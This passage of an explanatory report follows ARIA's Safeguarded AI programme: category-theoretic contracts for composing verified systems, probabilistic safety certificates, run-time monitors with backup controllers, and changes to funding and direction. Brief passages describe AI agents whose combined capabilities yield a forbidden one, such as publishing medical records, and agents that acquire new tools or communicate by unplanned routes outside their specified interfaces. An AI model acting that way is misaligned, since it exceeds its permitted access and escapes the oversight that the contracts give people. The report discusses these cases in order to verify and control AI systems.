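Capucci and Myers treat such inequalities as contracts with numbers in place of yes and no, and show that versions of COMP and SUBST hold for them. For the composite system to be input-to-state stable, two more conditions must be met. The assumption about the whole must concern only its outside input, and enough "slack" must remain. Slack is an allowance for the decay that the wiring uses up. With a = ky, b = kx and V = x² + y², the inequalities for the two stores add up to

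$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le\Big(2k^2-\frac12\Big)V.$$

The stores provide decay at a rate of ½ and the wiring uses up 2k² of it, so the pair is stable if k is below 0.5. At k = 0.5, the wiring uses up all the decay. The levels still stay within their limits, but a pair at (6, 6) remains there instead of returning to zero.

The paper's worked example is simpler than this because it joins two systems in series, with no feedback. The numerical contracts also fall outside the paper's general theorem, which does not allow for slack, so Capucci and Myers had to build a separate double category for them. This is a mild warning for a programme that wants one framework for many kinds of certificate.

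### Probabilistic guarantees

Dalrymple wanted to bound the probability of harm at one in ten thousand, but COMP doesn't give such bounds. The framework of Capucci and Myers includes machines whose next state is random, but a certificate still either holds or doesn't. In the simplest version, every possible next state must be safe. A test that instead accepts any step that ends safely with a probability of at least 0.9999 can fail for the whole even when every part passes. If two independent parts each end safely with a probability of exactly 0.9999, the probability that both do is only 0.99980001.

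The probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, however the failures are related. If each of 100 parts may fail with a probability of 0.0001, this bound is 1%. The true figure is just under 1% if the failures are independent, and 0.01% if the parts always fail together. An operator who doesn't know how the failures are related and wants 0.01% for the whole system must get each part down to one in a million. Risks also add up over time, so a risk of 0.0001 per step gives no useful bound after 10,000 steps. Feedback adds a further difficulty, because the bound for each part must hold even when its inputs react to what it has already done.

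Combining checks also lowers confidence in the evidence. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, two independent checks that hold with confidence c₁ and c₂ give a joint result with confidence c₁c₂. By that rule, a hundred independent checks at 99% would give a joint confidence of about 37%.

Good certificates already exist for a single random system. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If such a quantity is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 10,000 whenever the system is in danger, then the probability of ever reaching danger is at most one in 10,000. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) use supermartingales to bound from above the probability that a system leaves a chosen region. They prove that some region always bounds the probability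 of a shift-invariant requirement as tightly as one likes, or gives it exactly if the system has finitely many states. A requirement is shift-invariant if no finite beginning of a run affects whether it is met, as with "outages eventually stop for good". *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends completeness to a large class of requirements on infinite runs, such as "after every outage, power eventually returns", so every system that meets such a requirement with certainty has a certificate.

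These theorems treat the system as one block. Capucci and Myers believe their theory can be extended to supermartingales but leave this to future work. Without that extension, DOTS has rules for combining safety and stability certificates but not for the kind of bound the programme set out to prove. This gap is specific to DOTS. Other researchers have combined probabilistic guarantees about parts since at least 2010, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) continues that work.

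### Richer specifications and programs

Conditions on states also limit what a specification can express. *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (2025) shows how to turn regular logic, which has "and" and "there exists" but lacks "or" and "not", into a double-categorical structure for using diagrams to reason about systems. Amitai Nachmany explained the idea in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, an August 2026 talk at the Topos Institute. Nachmany listed stronger logics and worked certificates for particular Moore machines among the next steps, so this work is still some way from use.

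Software is further along. Aberlé (2026), in *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory*, represents a program's interface as a polynomial functor, which lists the possible requests and the answers each can receive. A specification adds a condition on the request and another on the answer. Aberlé proved that connecting verified programs with a wiring diagram gives a verified program, and formalised the whole framework in the proof assistant Agda. One example is a verified program that joins two lists. These diagrams are trees in which programs call other programs, so they have no direct counterpart to the feedback between the two stores.

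### What the parts leave out

Libkind and Myers acknowledge that one can't always derive all the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of its parts. Often one can derive some of it and study how that differs from the whole's full behaviour. *Obstructions to Compositionality* (2023) gives the example of networks where the only behaviour considered is which exits can be reached from which entrances.

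Suppose a western railway runs trains from A to P and from Q to R, and an eastern railway runs trains from P to Q and from R to Z. The shared stations P, Q and R form the border between them. Passengers can get from A to Z through P, Q and R, crossing the border three times. Now suppose the western railway's summary records only that passengers can get from A to P, and the eastern railway's only that they can get from R to Z. The combined summaries contain no route from A to Z, so a planner who relied on them to prove that Z was out of reach would be wrong. Adding the journeys that start and end at the border would fix this, but it would make each summary longer.

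Contracts can also be correct but too weak. With k = 0.5, a total of 12 in the two stores stays at 12, but separate limits on each store can't express this. The tightest such limits keep each store at or below 12, which allows a total of 24.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) raises a stronger-sounding objection. Spera models AI agents as sets of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities together produce another. The main proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two combined are not. For instance, one agent might be able to read medical records and another to publish web pages, so together they could publish the records.

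The theorem is correct and doesn't conflict with COMP. The two stores with k = 0.75 also pass their own checks separately but fail when combined. A contract for the first agent would need the assumption that nobody supplies u₂, and the wiring check would fail as soon as the second agent joined. Spera concedes that the phenomenon was already known in logic and computer security, and distinguishes the result from assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks a fixed composition against a requirement chosen beforehand.

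The result counts against testing agents one by one and then connecting them. Spera found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. The result also points to a weakness of contracts, which cover only the interactions specified in the interfaces. If agents acquire new tools or find an unplanned way to communicate, the diagram no longer describes them.

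### When the model is wrong

If the real x-store keeps 60% of its content instead of half, a level of 10 with an inflow of 5 becomes 11, even though every step of the proof was valid.

The programme's first reply is human audit, which Dalrymple had planned from the start. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people should focus their effort there. Composition helps because a battery expert can review the battery model without reading the rest. But it is easier to check what a model contains than to notice what is missing, and it may be nobody's job to look for influences between components.

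The second reply is to prove the guarantee for a whole class of models. Suppose each store keeps between 45% and 55% of its content. The contract then allows an inflow of only 4.5, because 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, and k must fall from 0.5 to 0.45. This is an improvement, but the stores can exchange less. The guarantee still doesn't cover a store that keeps 60%. A wide enough class would include that store, but it would restrict the operator more.

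The third is run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming data with the model. At a level of 4 with an inflow of 1, the original model predicts 3 and the faulty store shows 3.4, so the monitor can raise the alarm long before the level nears 10. Monitoring is probably the most useful response to unforeseen errors, provided that they show up in the data early and the operator has something safe to switch to. In one design that Dalrymple described, a verifier checks before each action that a backup controller could still return the system to a safe state, and hands control to the backup if the check fails. This check also uses a model, so the backup is only as reliable as that model is in the conditions that set off the alarm.

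## What have the funded teams produced, and how has the plan changed?

Capucci and Myers, who worked out the contract rules together, lead two of the 22 theory projects ARIA has funded under TA1.1. The plan was for many teams to solve separate problems and for one lead author to combine the results. It has changed a lot since 2024, mainly because AI advanced faster than ARIA expected.

### The spans proposal

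At the Birmingham meeting on 4 and 5 March 2024, participants voted on topics, then worked on them in small groups to find problems that one or a few students could solve within two years. ARIA reported an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should form two different double categories, both interpreted in something like spans. A span between two sets is a third set with a function to each of them.

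For the x-store, the third set could contain every possible run that starts at a level of at most 10. One function sends each run to its inflow history, and the other sends it to its level history. A specification can be a set of allowed pairs of histories, such as all pairs in which the level stays at or below 10 if the inflow never exceeds 5. The store meets the specification if some map sends each run to an allowed pair with the same two histories. Proof certificates would describe such maps, so models, specifications and proofs would share one mathematical setting.

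DOTS kept the double categories but put the systems in a separate module. Capucci and Myers attach their certificates to the states of a machine rather than to its runs, which makes the certificates easier to check because checking one step is enough.

### From one call to 22 projects

In its April 2024 call, ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The first projects would run until September 2025, followed by a second phase until September 2026 with an estimated budget of £1.9m. ARIA wanted each team to choose a problem that the final design would plausibly need to solve, rather than attempt the whole list of requirements. Each team was to state its problem precisely enough for a proof assistant. In the second phase, a lead author would produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for the rest of the programme to use.

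ARIA lists 22 projects. If the first-year funding ceiling held, they received an average of about £160,000 each. ARIA planned to judge them partly on whether other teams used their results, and to survey the teams about this twice a year. The survey is confidential, so outsiders have to rely on papers and lists of team members.

Myers leads the Topos Research UK team, which includes Libkind, Owen Lynch and David Spivak. The team's main result is DOTS, which other teams have taken up. Capucci's project concerns the logics in which people write specifications, and the contract rules connect that work to DOTS. LocalCharts' *Double-operadic systems theory* describes both Capucci and Myers as developing the theory. Corfield, who leads a project on the philosophy of applied category theory, has also worked with it. In September 2025, four months after Libkind and Myers released their paper, Corfield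 (2025), in *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories*, asked other category theorists to help make sense of its central definition, and engineers will need much more help than he did.

Amar Hadzihasanovic and Diana Kessler, at Tallinn University of Technology, set out to describe Petri nets that change mode. An ordinary Petri net has a fixed set of events, but when a power grid enters an emergency, for instance, new events become possible, such as cutting off a district to save the rest. Their project addresses ARIA's request for systems that switch between alternative modes.

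Sam Staton's team in Oxford works on probability, including the mixtures of known and unknown chances that ARIA wanted. The order in which a modeller lists events can affect the result when it shouldn't. Suppose a storm hits one of two power lines with equal probability, and a saboteur independently attacks one of them. If the modeller lists the saboteur first, the chance that both hit the same line is one half. If the modeller lists the storm first, the usual way of combining known and unknown chances lets the saboteur's choice depend on the storm, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

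ARIA reported in March 2024 that the programme's community had recently found a construction without this defect. Staton spoke on imprecise probability at the same meeting. Participants also discussed giving each unknown choice a name. A modeller can then calculate the probability separately for each choice the saboteur might make, and gets one half in either order. Wang's later theory of trajectories uses the same technique.

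Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, which can bound the probability of harm. Team member Alessandro Abate, who leads another project on certifying AI agents, wrote the 2025 theorems on such bounds with Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy. Capucci and Myers have not yet brought these certificates into DOTS.

Not every team uses category theory. Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE project at the University of York aims to build a single framework for checking systems that behave randomly. The framework is meant to handle probability and nondeterminism, discrete and continuous time, and partially observable systems, and to estimate unknown quantities from data. ARIA asked the categorical teams for something similar, so ULTIMATE is a natural comparison for their work.

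Two other projects deal with approximate comparisons between systems, which the rules of DOTS don't cover. Filippo Bonchi's team in Pisa studies distances between the behaviours of systems. Fernando Rosas, at the University of Sussex, studies "leaky" abstractions, aiming to balance accuracy against the computation required.

The clearest case of teams using each other's results is the group around DOTS. Most of the other links between teams come from people who belong to two of them. Lynch, for example, is on both the Topos and the Oxford teams, and Capucci also works on a logic for verified machine learning with Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey.

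### The narrowing of November 2025

In November 2025, about 60 people met in Edinburgh to work on the programme. John Baez, who was not involved, described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth. Myers was originally supposed to integrate many teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Dalrymple had now kept only a few teams on the main project and left the rest free to do whatever they wanted.

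According to Baez, three parts remained:

- The "categorical core" would be software for programming with the concepts of category theory. Baez thought that Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build it.
- DOTS would remain the general framework.
- Example applications would include coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data, such as the type of transformer on a repair van. Jade Master would work on these.

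Baez heard this in conversations with participants and apologised for any errors. His account fits ARIA's 2024 plan to move from exploration to one coherent solution. One risk of this choice is that a team with a good treatment of probability or approximation may now have little reason to make it fit DOTS, which still lacks rules for both.

Baez also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026. This appears to be the reference text ARIA planned in 2024. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a summer 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple still expected publication in September. He described the text as the theory needed for large, multi-scale world models that combine types of modelling with separate literatures.

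It is unclear whether the text came out on time. In early October, the Topos Institute's home page listed blog posts from June to 5 October, and none announced it. This is weak evidence, because the text could have appeared elsewhere. The underlying mathematics was still changing that summer. In July, Lambert and colleagues showed how to understand the modules of Libkind and Myers in terms of a different construction, the twisted double functor.

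### Software for models and for proofs

In the same interview, Dalrymple said the programme had so far funded mostly theory and that there was nothing yet for world modelling that people could "go and play with". He presumably meant tools that connect large world models to proofs, because software for building smaller models already exists.

CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a program in which several people can build formal models together. CatColab's *Set-theoretic models of double theories* explains how double categories can define the program's modelling languages. A *double theory* specifies the kinds of things and relationships in a language, and a model supplies particular instances of them.

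One example is a language for differential equations. It has one kind of thing, the state variable, and one kind of relationship, a contribution from a list of variables to a single variable. A contribution from (x₁, …, xₙ) to x adds the term

$$k\,x_1x_2\cdots x_n$$

to the rate of change of x. In an epidemic, new infections are a contribution from the list (susceptible, infected) to infected. In the continuous version of the two stores, the flow ky is a contribution from y to x. To add another language, a developer can write down another double theory instead of designing a new notation from nothing. This is a small working version of the meta-ontology that TA1.1 was meant to find.

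The start-up HASH makes Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets, and leads the programme's project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. HASH has also released hgres, a typed database engine for graphs, and the query language HashQL. The company considers these tools close to what ARIA wants from the programme's infrastructure. So far they store and retrieve models, and HASH says it would like to offer probabilistic proofs of safety in future.

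Another program, Kolm, is meant to check proofs, and Dalrymple called it the proof assistant for Safeguarded AI. It is also a decentralised database, so that very many AI agents can work on one large proof while Kolm checks each addition. The developers plan to let Kolm accept proofs already checked by Lean, the most widely used proof assistant among mathematicians. They had only begun to write the code in summer 2026. Dalrymple expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

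Ammann says that when people or AI agents change a model at the same time, such a database should identify any constraint their changes violate. Ordinary version-control software compares lines of text. If one agent raises the flow between the two stores and another lowers the inflow limit of the x-store, the edited lines may not conflict, even though the wiring no longer meets the contract. Ammann names category theory as one of five foundations for this infrastructure, alongside distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers.

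### From machine learning to tooling

Theory has always been a small part of the budget. On the 2024 figures, it would cost at most about £5.4m over two years, out of £59m for the whole programme. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m for the two software strands, which cover infrastructure and the ways people work with AI (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*, 2025). The largest single award was to be £18m for machine learning.

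ARIA intended to give that £18m to one organisation, which would have trained AI systems to write world models in the new languages, search for proofs and produce controllers that could be certified. Shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of these abilities anyway. The officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" In November, Dalrymple told ARIA that he had quickly agreed, as had the chief executive.

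His forecast looks sound. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics and supplied machine-checked proofs for many of their results, so finding proofs is unlikely to limit the supply of certificates for long. Producing world models and specifications worth proving things about will be harder.

ARIA moved the £18m to the tooling strand, which includes theory, infrastructure and the tools for working with AI. Dalrymple had first aimed the strand at controllers for physical systems such as power grids, but in November 2025 he widened its purpose to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people can audit. At about the same time, ARIA narrowed the theory.

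In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. According to ARIA, the change did not affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 keeps the bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". It drops the hope for early international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, and makes society's resilience the main aim.

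Dalrymple had reached a similar view. His original plan assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt a safe method. He now considers this politically unrealistic, largely because of China's effort to build its own advanced chipmaking machines. He instead expects well-behaved AI systems to use the tools to prove things to each other and join forces against rogue ones. He still wants explicit world models, and still expects proofs to combine guarantees across scales by assume-guarantee reasoning. Such a model should support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, for example, even if it can't forecast any particular hurricane. He thinks auditing a full set of scientific models could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

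### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and put the money for applications into cybersecurity, because AI was getting better at attacking software and the new focus might produce results sooner. In November 2025, Dalrymple's favourite idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

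In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann made the case for a £20m call that closed in July 2026. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, whereas fixing them one by one leaves attackers free to find the next. The labour required had held this approach back. Verifying seL4, a small, 9,300-line operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. Ammann pointed to a 2025 benchmark on which general-purpose AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but for only 44% and 27% in two others.

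ARIA chose eight projects, which share £22m. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team tries to break what they build. ARIA has since opened a rolling call that offers £2.5m to £3.5m to each additional team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

ARIA did not ask these teams to use TA1.1's languages. Ammann invited applicants to take "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", and ARIA's summary of the eight projects mentions machine-checked proofs but not category theory. Some teams may still use the categorical tools, but probably few rely on them, since Kolm had barely started when the call closed. The tools are also less necessary for software than for a power grid, because a programming language can have exact rules, while a model of a grid has to include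 weather, machines and people. If the eight projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can make proofs practical, but little evidence about whether category theory is the right way to join models of the physical world.
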